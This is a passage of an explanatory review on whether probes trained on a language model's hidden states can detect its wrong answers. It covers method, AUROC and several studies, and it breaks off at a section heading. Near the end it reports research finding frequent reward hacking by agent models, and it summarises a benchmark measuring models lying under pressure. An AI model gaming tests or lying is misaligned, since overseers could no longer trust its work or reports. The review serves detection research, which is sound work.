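# Can a verifier trained on a model's own hidden states be trusted to judge that model's answers?

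## How a verifier reads a model's hidden states

A language model answers questions by continuing text, and its answers tend to read equally well whether they are true or false. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an open model of about 600 billion parameters for Kalai's birthday, told it to reply only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. They attribute such guesses to training and grading schemes that reward a lucky guess but give no credit for admitting ignorance. A hidden-state verifier is a small classifier that uses little compute and serves as a safeguard against wrong answers. It takes as input the numbers a model computes while it answers, and estimates the probability that the answer is wrong.

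Here, the generator is the language model whose answers the verifier judges, and an error is an answer that is false or fails the task, whatever the cause. Researchers use "hallucination" more loosely. Kalai and colleagues use it for plausible falsehoods, while *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) uses it for text that the supplied source does not support, even if the text is true. Building a verifier requires access to the generator's hidden states, which outsiders lack for most commercial systems, so most of the evidence comes from open models of roughly 1 to 70 billion parameters.

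### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A generator works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes that vector through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step adds information from earlier tokens to the vector, and a small neural network then adds an output computed from the vector itself. After the last layer, the generator converts the latest token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

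A hidden state is the vector for one token at one layer. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) reports experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model with 28 layers. Each of its hidden states has 3,584 numbers, which makes about 100,000 numbers per token across all layers. None of these numbers has a predefined meaning, and it takes experiments to find out whether some combination of them tracks the correctness of an answer.

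A hidden state depends only on the prompt and the text up to that point, so researchers can save it during generation or recover it later by running the finished text back through the model. Some of the best-known experiments use the second method to get hidden states for sentences that people wrote.

### Building the verifier

A recent experiment by Li and colleagues shows the steps in a fairly simple form. They gave Qwen2.5-7B multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity and kept 1,750 answers. They labelled an answer an error if its letter differed from the reference answer. Labelling is harder for free text, and a later section covers how it can go wrong. For each answer, they saved one hidden state, at the token of the answer letter, from the layer 70% of the way through the model. They chose that fraction in advance to avoid trying every layer and reporting only the best result.

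The classifier itself is a logistic regression, the simplest kind of probe:

p(error) = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state, a list of 3,584 numbers, and w is a list of weights, one for each number. The product w·h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, and b shifts the total up or down. The sigmoid converts the total to a value between 0 and 1, so a total of 0 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes 0.88 and −2 becomes 0.12. Training adjusts w and b to maximize the probability that the formula gives to the labels in the training data, and leaves the generator unchanged. Geometrically, w is a direction in a space of 3,584 dimensions, and the probe measures how far along that direction a hidden state lies.

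With so many weights, a probe can fit almost any training data. Li and colleagues trained on about 1,400 answers at a time, and 3,584 weights are generally enough to separate 1,400 points perfectly even if the labels are random. A good score on the training data is therefore almost no evidence that the probe will work on new answers. The usual defences are to penalize large weights and to test on held-out answers. Li and colleagues did both. They split the data into five parts and tested on each part after training on the other four. CH-Wang and colleagues instead set aside 20% of their data for the final test and another 10% for decisions such as when to stop training.

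Designs differ mainly in which hidden states they use. CH-Wang and colleagues trained a separate probe at each half-layer of Llama 2 13B, and also tried probes that take a weighted average over all tokens of the answer. Detection reached 95% of its peak as early as layer 4 and was best between layers 10 and 20 on most tasks. Other designs replace the logistic regression with a small neural network.

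### AUROC, and what counts as a fair test

The standard score for a verifier is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct answer. A verifier that scores at random gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Five invented answers are enough to compute it by hand:

| Answer | Correct? | p(error) |
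|---|---|---|
| A | no | 0.90 |
| B | yes | 0.60 |
| C | no | 0.40 |
| D | yes | 0.30 |
| E | yes | 0.10 |

Pairing each of the two errors with each of the three correct answers gives six pairs. Answer A outscores B, D and E. Answer C outscores D and E but not B. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83 (a tie would count as half). Li and colleagues' probe achieved a similar AUROC, 0.829, on Qwen2.5-7B.

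AUROC measures only how well a verifier ranks answers. In this table, flagging every answer above 0.5 classifies three of the five correctly. Lowering the cut-off to 0.35 raises that to four without changing the ranking. The proportion of flags that are correct also depends on how many answers are wrong. Suppose the verifier catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct answers at some cut-off. If 500 of 1,000 answers are wrong, it correctly flags 400 answers and wrongly flags 50. If only 50 are wrong, it correctly flags 40 and wrongly flags 95, with the same AUROC.

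The choice of test data matters more than either. In an in-distribution test, the held-out answers come from the same dataset as the training answers. Scores on these tests can be very high. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs of at least 0.997 for probes on HaluEval-QA, a collection of question-answering hallucinations, for all three models tested. An out-of-distribution test uses a different kind of data. For example, *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) describes verifiers trained on long factual answers and short trivia answers, and tested on data that included medical conversations and mathematics problems. A deployed verifier will have to judge answers to questions that weren't in its training set, so the out-of-distribution score is usually more informative.

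### Where the idea came from

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models of up to 52 billion parameters to predict, from a question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained the prediction on how many were right. They called the prediction P(IK), for "I know". Their method differs from a probe in that it trained the whole model, not just a small classifier on top. The largest model reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. Without further training, it reached 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.606 on LAMBADA, a story-completion task. With LAMBADA in the training data, it reached 0.853 on that task.

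"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" also tests whether P(IK) reflects what a particular model knows or just how hard a question is. It compares two models of equal size with different training histories, A and B, on trivia questions that only one of them got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only A got right and 0.408 on those only B got right. Model B's average was 0.477 on the questions only B got right and 0.409 on the others, so both models showed some self-knowledge, but not much. When both were trained to predict A's successes, they did equally well (0.863). When both were trained to predict B's successes, B did somewhat better (0.872) than A (0.846). Most of the predictive power evidently came from something either model could extract from the question.

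In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) introduced SAPLMA, the first well-known verifier on frozen hidden states. They assembled 6,084 true and false statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics, they took a fact from a table ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1") and made the false version by swapping in a value from another row. They fed each statement to a model, saved the hidden state at the final token from one of five layers, and trained SAPLMA, a small neural network, to tell true from false. They always trained on five topics and tested on the sixth, so that the classifier could not succeed by memorising facts about the test topic.

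Half the statements were true, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Using the best layer of each model, SAPLMA averaged 71% on OPT-6.7b and 83% on Llama 2 7B. Accuracy varied widely by topic. On Llama 2, it was 92% for statements about cities and 69% for those about chemical elements. A classifier of the same design reached 54% using sentence vectors from BERT, an older and smaller language model, which suggests that the wording alone revealed little about whether a statement was true.

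Azaria and Mitchell tested their verifier, SAPLMA, on sentences they had composed and, in a harder test, on 245 statements that OPT-6.7b wrote and three people fact-checked. On the model's statements, accuracy fell to between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer. SAPLMA called about 70% of them true when fewer than half were. It was better at ranking true statements above false ones, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. After Azaria and Mitchell tuned the cut-off on some of the statements, accuracy on the rest rose to between 65% and 71%. The drop matters because a verifier is meant to judge the generator's own output. More recent studies, including that of Li and colleagues, mostly train and test on answers the generator produced.

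### The rivals

A verifier that reads hidden states is only worth having if it adds something to other methods of judging a model's answers. Some of these methods use only the text of the answer, and some also use the probabilities the generator assigned to its tokens. Hidden-state methods need access to the generator's internals.

Token probability takes the least extra computation, since the generator already computes it. Multiplying the probabilities of all tokens gives a probability for the whole answer, and a low value suggests uncertainty. The value also depends on the answer's length and on how common its words are, and adjusting for length corrects only part of the problem. In an example from Azaria and Mitchell, OPT-6.7b gave "The Earth is flat" a probability about 18,000 times higher than "The world is round and rotates". SAPLMA, their classifier trained on hidden states, put the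 chance of truth at 3% for the first statement and 62% for the second.

Researchers can also ask the model to judge its own answer. Kadavath and colleagues showed a model an answer it had proposed, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as the score, P(True). Without worked examples in the prompt, the probabilities were mostly near 50%. They became more useful on short answers when the prompt also listed several other answers sampled from the model. Models of every size judged answers from smaller models more accurately than they judged their own.

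Semantic entropy measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers to each question and grouped those that entail one another, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. The entropy is −Σ pₖ log pₖ, where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the correct protein variant and sometimes a similar but incorrect one. A six-to-four split would give an entropy of 0.67 (with natural logarithms), while ten answers with the same meaning would give zero. Over 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a logistic regression on the generator's final hidden state.

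A more recent comparison is less one-sided. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) gives these AUROCs for Llama 3.2 3B on general trivia and two biomedical datasets, with two probes, one of which (SE) predicts semantic entropy from hidden states:

| Method | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.664 | 0.656 | 0.690 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.884 | 0.737 | 0.688 |
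| SE probe | 0.723 | 0.697 | 0.626 |
| PC probe | 0.813 | 0.669 | 0.642 |

Semantic entropy clearly performs best on trivia, but on MedicalQA the four methods score within about one standard deviation of each other. Semantic entropy also takes more computation than a probe, because it needs many extra answers rather than a single weighted sum. It fails completely when the generator repeats the same mistake. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), every sample had the same meaning for between 39% and 99% of hallucinated queries, depending on the dataset.

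Finally, a separate model can judge the text. GPT-4 classified 84.4% of OPT-6.7b's 245 statements correctly, well above SAPLMA, but GPT-4 is a far stronger model than OPT-6.7b. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) examines systems in which a cheap model answers and a verifier passes doubtful answers to an expensive one. GPT-4.1 missed few errors as the verifier, and weaker judges missed more. But GPT-4.1 also rejected some correct answers, sending 46% of answers to the expensive model when 39% were wrong.

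### Errors are not lies

Azaria and Mitchell use the word "lying" in their paper's title, but none of their experiments involved a lie in the ordinary sense. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from the model's own belief and is meant to make someone accept it as true. A model's "belief" here is the answer it gives consistently when asked neutrally, without pressure. A model is inaccurate when its belief is false. For example, the US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%. If a model gives this figure when asked neutrally but writes "below 5%" in a press statement it is under pressure to produce, it has lied. If it says "below 5%" both times, it is inaccurate but has not lied.

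Ren and colleagues found that, across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with the computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60).

The distinction between lies and honest mistakes matters for a verifier because a lie involves a conflict between what the model represents as true and what it outputs, which a classifier might detect. An honest mistake need not involve such a conflict. Farquhar and colleagues further separate arbitrary answers, which change from one sample to the next, from consistent errors learned from faulty training data. Arbitrary answers may well leave traces of uncertainty in the hidden states, but it is much less clear what trace a consistent error would leave.

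### Three views of the verifier

On the most favourable view, hidden states contain a real signal of error, which a probe can use to detect mistakes that are not apparent from the answer's text. On a second view, the verifier relies on the same representations that produced the answer, so if the generator represents a falsehood as true, the verifier will also judge it correct. On a third view, a probe mostly learns features that correlate with errors in its training data, such as topic, difficulty or answer length, and will fail where those correlations no longer hold.

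## The view that hidden states reveal errors

A generator's hidden states may reveal errors because little of its computation reaches its output. At each step, the generator reduces a vector of thousands of numbers to a single token. The vector may contain information about the correct answer that does not affect which token is chosen. Training does not rule this out, since it rewards a model for predicting likely text, and the likely continuation of a question is not always the true one. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) suggest that this is one reason a model may keep giving a wrong answer even though its hidden states favour the right one. If they are right, many errors involve a mismatch between the model's hidden states and its answer that a classifier can learn to recognise.

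This view has a weak form and a strong form, which the literature often conflates. The weak form is that hidden states predict errors better than the visible output does, perhaps because they show uncertainty. The strong form is that the generator has the right answer but does not give it. Plenty of evidence supports the weak form, but the strong form is much harder to establish.

### The signal at the answer tokens

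Orgad and colleagues tested four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on ten datasets, and counted any kind of error as a hallucination. They let the models answer in full sentences, so they had to choose which token's hidden state to read. Many earlier probes read the last token of the reply, but in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", that token comes well after the answer itself. Orgad and colleagues read the hidden state at "Hartford" instead. They call this an exact answer token, meaning one whose replacement would change whether the answer is correct, and they used a language model to find such tokens.

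These are their AUROCs for two models on trivia questions, on Winobias (which tests whether gender stereotypes mislead a model about whom a pronoun refers to) and on mathematics problems. The first row uses no probe, only the lowest raw score that the generator gave to any token of the answer:

| Method | Mistral 7B: trivia | Winobias | Maths | Llama 3 8B: trivia | Winobias | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
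| Lowest token score | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Probe, end of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probe, last token of reply | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe, exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Moving the probe from the last token to the answer token helps everywhere, but the gain on trivia is 0.14 for Mistral and only 0.02 for Llama. The signal is strong just after the question, weakens as the model writes, peaks at the answer tokens and rises again towards the end. A plausible reason for the peak is that a hidden state mostly serves to predict the next token, so by the end of a long reply it carries less information about the answer.

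The second row calls for some caution because the probe already reaches 0.72 to 0.82 at the end of the question, before the model has written an answer. At that point, the probe can only be estimating whether this model tends to get this sort of question right. Reading the answer token adds 0.06 to 0.23 to the score, and only that increase can reflect the particular answer given.

Orgad and colleagues also tested each probe on the other nine datasets. Most scored above chance, but the scoring was generous, because a probe that ranked answers backwards, with an AUROC of 0.3, was counted as 0.7. The probes rarely beat the lowest token score, which needs no hidden states. When they did, it was mostly between tasks that call on similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models encode truth in several skill-specific ways. If they are right, a hidden-state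 verifier can work well, but each kind of task may need its own.

In a further experiment, Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, sorted the questions by the pattern of answers, and trained probes to recognise each pattern from the hidden states of a single reply. Across the four models, AUROCs were 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that drew more than ten different answers, and 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. Probes evidently detect uncertainty much more easily than a mistake the model makes consistently, and critics of these verifiers start from this difference.

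### Right answers that the model does not give

Orgad and colleagues offer evidence for the strong form of the view. They used a probe to pick, from the 30 sampled answers, the one it scored as most likely to be correct. This raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B Instruct on all three tasks. The gain was minimal on trivia questions that the model mostly got right. Where the model mostly gave one wrong answer but sometimes the right one, or gave no consistent answer, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points in some cases. They infer that the model can encode which answer is correct and still give a different one.

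The experiment supports something slightly weaker. The probe compared hidden states from different replies, and in at least one of them the model had already written the correct answer. So the hidden states look different once the right answer is on the page, which is a form of recognition. Whether the right answer is also present while the model writes a wrong one is a separate matter. (Gekhman and colleagues have since defined and measured such "hidden knowledge", which a later section covers.)

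Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, tested this more directly with addition, where the right answer is indisputable. They had Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, add pairs of three-digit numbers with sums below 1,000. The model got 3,329 of 319,972 problems wrong, about 1%. The hundreds digit was wrong in all but one of these errors, so they studied only that digit. They picked 800 problems, about half of which the model had answered wrongly, and saved the hidden state at the equals sign, just before the model writes its answer.

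At each layer, one set of probes was trained to predict the digit the model was about to write, and another to predict the correct digit. In the last few layers, the best probes in each set were right more than 90% of the time. The two digits differ whenever the model makes an error, so a probe that had only learned to read the model's output would find the correct digit on about half the problems. Even if the probe was right on every problem the model solved, an overall accuracy of 90% implies that it found the correct digit in about 80% of the errors.

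The shape of the probe mattered. Simple linear regression, which treats the digit as a quantity growing steadily in one direction, failed at every layer. The digits turned out to lie roughly on a circle, and a probe built for that shape did about as well as a small neural network:

θ = atan2(w₁·h, w₂·h), predicted digit = 10θ / 2π

Here h is the hidden state, and w₁ and w₂ are two lists of weights that project it onto a plane. The angle θ of the projected point, from 0 to 2π, gives the digit. Logistic regression with a separate list of weights for each digit also worked.

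Sun and colleagues detected errors by running two probes and flagging a problem when they gave different digits. They also trained classifiers to predict directly whether an answer was correct. Most of these detectors were over 90% accurate, and some approached 95%, on a balanced test set where guessing would give 50%. But at the model's natural error rate of about 1%, a detector that catches 95% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct answers would raise about five false alarms for every error it catches.

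The detectors also worked fairly well on word problems that involve only addition. When the model wrote each step as an equation, detectors trained on bare sums were about 85% accurate without further training. When it wrote its reasoning in free text, the best detector, trained on sums with a wider range of numbers, was 72% accurate. Results were similar for Phi-3, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, on bare sums and on word problems solved with equations.

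Sun and colleagues then tried using the detector to correct the model's errors. Of 685 reasoning steps, it flagged 178 that were wrong and 22 that were correct. They told the model that the flagged step looked suspicious and asked it to redo the calculation. The most effective wording fixed 11.8% of the wrong steps and left all the correct ones intact. Asking again seldom produced the right sum, even if it was already in the hidden states.

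Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) studied failures where the answer is in the prompt in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*. A typical prompt sets KEY1 to "apple", adds a few hundred tokens of filler, sets KEY2 to "banana", adds more filler and asks for KEY1. In a harder version, the prompt assigns several values to the same key and asks for the first. They made the tasks more difficult by scattering the competing wrong value through the filler. They call a wrong reply a procedural hallucination, meaning a failure to produce a value that the prompt unambiguously determines.

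They focused on wrong-word errors, in which the model named one of about 50 permitted words but not the correct one, and counted replies that named no permitted word separately. For each condition, they ran Qwen2.5-3B on 800 prompts and trained a linear probe on half of them to predict the correct word from the final layer. They then tested the probe on the wrong-word errors in the other half, where guessing would succeed about 2% of the time.

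| Task | Filler tokens | Model's accuracy | Probe's accuracy on wrong-word errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 256 | 20.0% | 73.9% |
| Two keys | 512 | 0.0% | 39.0% |
| First value of one key | 256 | 6.9% | 35.4% |
| First value of one key | 512 | 0.0% | 12.4% |

The paper's abstract gives only the highest of these four figures, but all four are well above chance. With two keys and 512 tokens of filler, the model never answered correctly, but the probe still recovered the right word in 39% of the wrong-word errors. The probe's accuracy falls as the filler grows, so at longer distances some of the information seems to be missing from the final hidden state, or at least harder to read. Halfway through the model, the same kind of probe reached at most 8.3% accuracy. The correct word becomes readable at this position only in the later layers, much as the correct digit did in the arithmetic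 experiments.

### "Present but not used"

Karim and colleagues give this phrase a mathematical definition. Let V be the correct value, H the hidden state from which the model answers, and Y the permitted word that the model rates highest. Mutual information, written I(V;H), measures how much knowing H reduces uncertainty about V. They call I(V;H) the available information and I(V;Y) the used information, and define the model's routing efficiency as

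η = I(V;Y) / I(V;H)

Since the model computes Y from H, the used information cannot exceed the available information, and η lies between 0 and 1. A value near 0 means the hidden state contains the answer but the model's output mostly doesn't reflect it. Likewise, a probe's predictions cannot contain more information about V than H does. So if a probe's predictions have higher mutual information with V than the model's own choices do, the model is leaving information unused.

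With 50 equally likely values, complete knowledge of V provides ln 50, or 3.91 nats, of information (nats are units based on natural logarithms). On the easier two-key task, the model's best permitted word was correct 25.5% of the time, which implies that the model used at least 0.45 nats. Karim and colleagues apply the same formula to the probe's 73.9% and get 2.32 nats. They call this figure a proxy because it covers only error trials, on which the 50 values may no longer be equally likely. The 0.45 figure is a minimum, and wrong choices can also carry information about the right one, so the two numbers suggest a large gap but don't prove it.

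Researchers can use activation patching to study where the answer gets lost. They copy the output of one component from a run where the model succeeds into a run where it fails, and measure how far the model shifts towards the right answer. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, copying the output of the attention step in layer 33 moved the model 18% of the way from failure to success. Copying the output of the small neural network in layer 35 moved it 20% in the opposite direction. Late attention steps also helped and late networks also hurt in two other models, which suggests that the error takes its final form close to the output.

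Repeating the correct assignments every 128 tokens raised Qwen2.5-3B's score on the two-key task with 1,024 tokens of filler from 0 to 399 out of 400. The model can evidently do the task when the evidence is nearby. But the repetition puts the answer back into the prompt, so the result does not show that the model could have used a value it already held.

### Long replies, image captions and cheating

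Sums and key-value prompts have one known answer in one known place. Long replies contain many statements, any of which may be wrong, and models are poor at finding their own mistakes in them. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* reports AUROCs of only 0.58 to 0.68 when Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B judged their own long texts, well below their results on short trivia answers. The paper also describes probes trained to flag invented names, dates and citations, using tokens labelled with the help of web searches. On Llama 3.3 70B, the probes reached 0.90, against 0.71 for semantic entropy, according to a summary published by MATS, a research training programme in AI safety. This fits the idea that hidden states contain information missing from a model's judgements of its own text, although the labelled examples also gave the probes an advantage.

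In *CLOSE*, Wang and Lai (2026) compare hidden states with self-questioning more closely, using models that describe images. An error is an object that the caption mentions but the image does not contain. For each object in the caption, they showed the model the image without the caption and asked whether the object was there. The model answered "no" for 44% to 62% of the objects it had wrongly mentioned. Its probability of "yes" separated real objects from missing ones with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95, so self-questioning is a much stronger alternative to hidden states here than in long texts.

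When asked, the model affirmed the remaining 38% to 56% of invented objects. Wang and Lai grouped objects by the model's probability of "yes", so that each group held real and invented objects affirmed with about equal confidence. Within these groups, self-questioning had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.77. Adding a linear classifier on the hidden state from when the model first wrote the object's name raised the AUROC to between 0.65 and 0.86. The classifier placed 68% to 82% of the confidently affirmed invented objects among the riskiest 35% of all objects, compared with 17% to 29% of the real objects that the model also affirmed.

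Those figures come from the development images, which Wang and Lai also used to choose layers and settings, and they do not offer them as evidence of generalisation. On the test runs, adding the hidden states improved the overall AUROC by 0.008 to 0.023 for the two main models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. The practical gain was modest but real. With the refusal rate set to 20% of objects on 500 test images, self-questioning alone left 204 invented objects in LLaVA's captions and removed 76 real ones. The combined verifier left 177 and removed 50. (These counts exclude mistakes by the scoring script, such as treating the colour orange as a fruit.)

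Wang and Lai's training method hints at what their classifier detects. They trained it without labels, using only four signals taken from the hidden states. One signal is how much the hidden state changes when a plain grey image replaces the real one. If it hardly changes, the model probably wrote the word out of linguistic habit rather than because of anything in the image. This signal reflects how the model arrived at a word, so it can reveal an error even if nothing in the model represents the object as absent. It therefore supports the weak form of the view more than the strong one.

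The boldest recent claim of self-knowledge concerns reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by copying a memorised solution. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire studied three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three benchmarks for agents. It found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts, and a direction in the hidden states that accompanies the behaviour. The researchers found this direction using a difference in means, which involved averaging the hidden states for each of two contrasting sets of simple synthetic code examples and subtracting one average from the other.

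Goodfire reports that its probes catch cases missed by language models that read the agent's written reasoning, and that they generalize well beyond their training data. To check what the direction means, its researchers looked for the internet texts that activate it most. One describes manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests rather than in ordinary use. Another describes an image-processing system that cheated by hiding information in a faint signal. So the direction responds to the general idea of gaming a measure, and is less likely to reflect an accidental quirk of the code examples. The texts don't show whether it tracks the model's own conduct, since a model that reasons about hidden tests and then decides not to exploit them might activate it too. Cheating, like lying, is also easier for a verifier to detect than an honest mistake, because an agent that copies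 an answer despite instructions to solve the problem has probably processed both the instruction and the shortcut.

### Whether the probe does the work itself

A trained probe might get the right answer by solving the problem itself instead of reading the generator's result. A hidden state can preserve much of the prompt, so a flexible enough classifier could extract the two numbers in a sum and add them, whatever the generator had done. This can matter even if the only goal is to catch errors, because such a probe will fail on problems too hard for a small classifier, where a probe that reads the generator's result could still be useful.

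*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a check for a related problem in linguistics. Researchers had trained probes to identify parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model, and took high accuracy as a sign that ELMo encodes grammar. Hewitt and Liang added a control task in which each word in the vocabulary got a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. Because the tags were random, ELMo would not have encoded them, and a probe could succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

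A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The neural network could have achieved its score on real tags largely by memorising, so that score is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting the network's internal layer from 1,000 units to 10 left its accuracy on real tags almost unchanged at 97.2% and lowered its accuracy on random tags to 80.6%. Dropout, a popular safeguard that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, did not reliably improve selectivity.

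*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but objects to this design. In real text, "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best way to solve the control task is therefore pure memorisation, so the control task is a poor match for the task it is supposed to calibrate.

The design also needs to change before it can test error verifiers. If researchers gave each answer a random label, any probe would score about 0.5 on new answers, because the training labels would not help it predict the new ones. A more informative control would train the same probe on the same hidden states to predict something the generator had no reason to compute, such as the difference between two numbers it was asked to add. If the probe did as well on the difference as on the sum, researchers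 could learn little about the generator from the probe's success with the sum.

Sun and colleagues come closest to such a control. They trained small neural networks to read the digits of the two input numbers at layer 5, with 88% to 100% accuracy. If the probes for the correct sum were doing the addition themselves, they should also have succeeded at layer 5, since both numbers were available there, but they succeeded only in much later layers. Sun and colleagues conclude that the probes probably refine partial, noisy information about the result that the model has already computed. The probes could still be doing the addition, however, because the later layers may hold the two numbers in a form that is easier to add.

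Karim and colleagues report no control task, but their probe has less to learn because it is linear and the correct value is a word in the prompt. It also performs near chance on earlier layers, so it is unlikely to be exploiting some regularity in which words tend to be correct. Wang and Lai instead never train their classifier on true labels, so it cannot learn the task from them. At the layers they chose, it still reached 90% to 94% of the performance of a probe trained on true labels. Orgad and colleagues compare their probes mainly with other detectors and other token positions. Those comparisons show that the probes are useful, but not how much of the task the probes learn themselves.

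Even a perfect control would not show that the generator could have used the information the probe reads. Showing that would require changing the hidden state along the direction the probe uses and checking whether the answer changes too. The patching experiments of Karim and colleagues are a step towards this, but they replaced the whole output of a component, which contains much more than the correct word.

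## The view that the verifier shares the model's blind spots

If a model learned a falsehood in training, it may recall it exactly as it recalls a true fact. The error may then involve neither uncertainty nor a mismatch between what the model represents and what it writes, and so leave no trace in the hidden states. On this view, the verifier inherits the generator's blind spot for such errors. Missing them is dangerous because the generator makes them with confidence.

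### The overlap argument

The prompt and answer x and the generator's weights θ determine every hidden state, h = f(x; θ), and the verifier's score depends only on h. The verifier never checks the answer against outside evidence. It can therefore tell new errors from correct answers only if the two groups tend to have different hidden states. If the hidden states of both groups have the same distribution, no classifier that uses only those states can do better than chance.

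Partial overlap sets a ceiling. For any rule that flags answers, take the share of errors it flags and subtract the share of correct answers it flags. Let δ be the largest difference that any rule could achieve. It is 0 if the two groups have identical distributions and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Since the difference cannot exceed δ at any cut-off,

AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)² / 2

The ceiling is 0.5 when δ is 0, 0.68 when δ is 0.2 and 0.92 when δ is 0.6. It applies equally to a logistic regression and a large neural network. A high AUROC on new answers is good evidence that the hidden states differ, but a low one is weaker evidence that they don't, because the classifier may just have been too simple, been trained on too few examples or used the wrong layer.

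A verifier can catch an error even when the generator represents the wrong answer as true, because the verifier's training labels come from outside the generator. Suppose a generator represents many false claims about metals as true. Its hidden states for questions about metals almost certainly differ from those for other topics, so a verifier trained on enough labelled answers about metals can learn to rate the generator's answers on that topic as less likely to be correct. Labels help much less with an isolated error in an area where the generator is usually right, or with an area missing from the training data.

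If this view is right, verifiers should do worse on errors that arise through ordinary recall, and how well they detect these errors should depend heavily on whether they saw similar ones in training.

### Errors that come from ordinary recall

A model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names appear together so often in its training data. The same association helps it with many true statements, since Obama lived and worked there. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) call this kind of false answer an associated hallucination. They call a false answer an unassociated hallucination when it draws on no strong association with the subject, such as when a model gives a plausible city as the birthplace of someone it knows nothing about.

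The researchers gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 prompts, each asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. Llama answered 3,506 correctly. To sort its 8,787 errors, the researchers blocked attention from the tokens of the person's name and measured how much the model's probabilities for the next token changed. They classed an error as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. Of Llama's errors, 1,406 (16%) were associated.

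Cheang and colleagues then trained separate detectors for each type, using 1,000 errors and 1,000 correct answers, and tested them on 200 of each. These are the average AUROCs over five random splits:

| Method | Llama: associated | Llama: unassociated | Mistral: associated | Mistral: unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probe, subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
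| Probe, attention weights | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Subject's popularity | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

The drop from 0.93 to 0.69 is large, but the last-token probe is still the best method on associated errors, where token probability is no better than chance. The baseline in the bottom row uses only the monthly page views of the person's Wikipedia article, yet it reaches 0.87 on Llama's unassociated errors. These errors mostly concern obscure people. Among the least popular subjects, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. Among the most popular, the figures were 34% and 14%. A probe can get much of its score on unassociated errors by detecting that the generator has little information about the person.

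Cheang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama to decline questions like those behind its unassociated errors while still answering those it got right. On new questions, the tuned model declined 82% of those that had originally produced unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had produced associated errors. That was close to the 29.5% it declined among questions it had originally answered correctly. Training it instead to decline questions that had produced associated errors raised its refusal rate on new questions of that kind only to 33%.

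### Whether the split builds in the overlap

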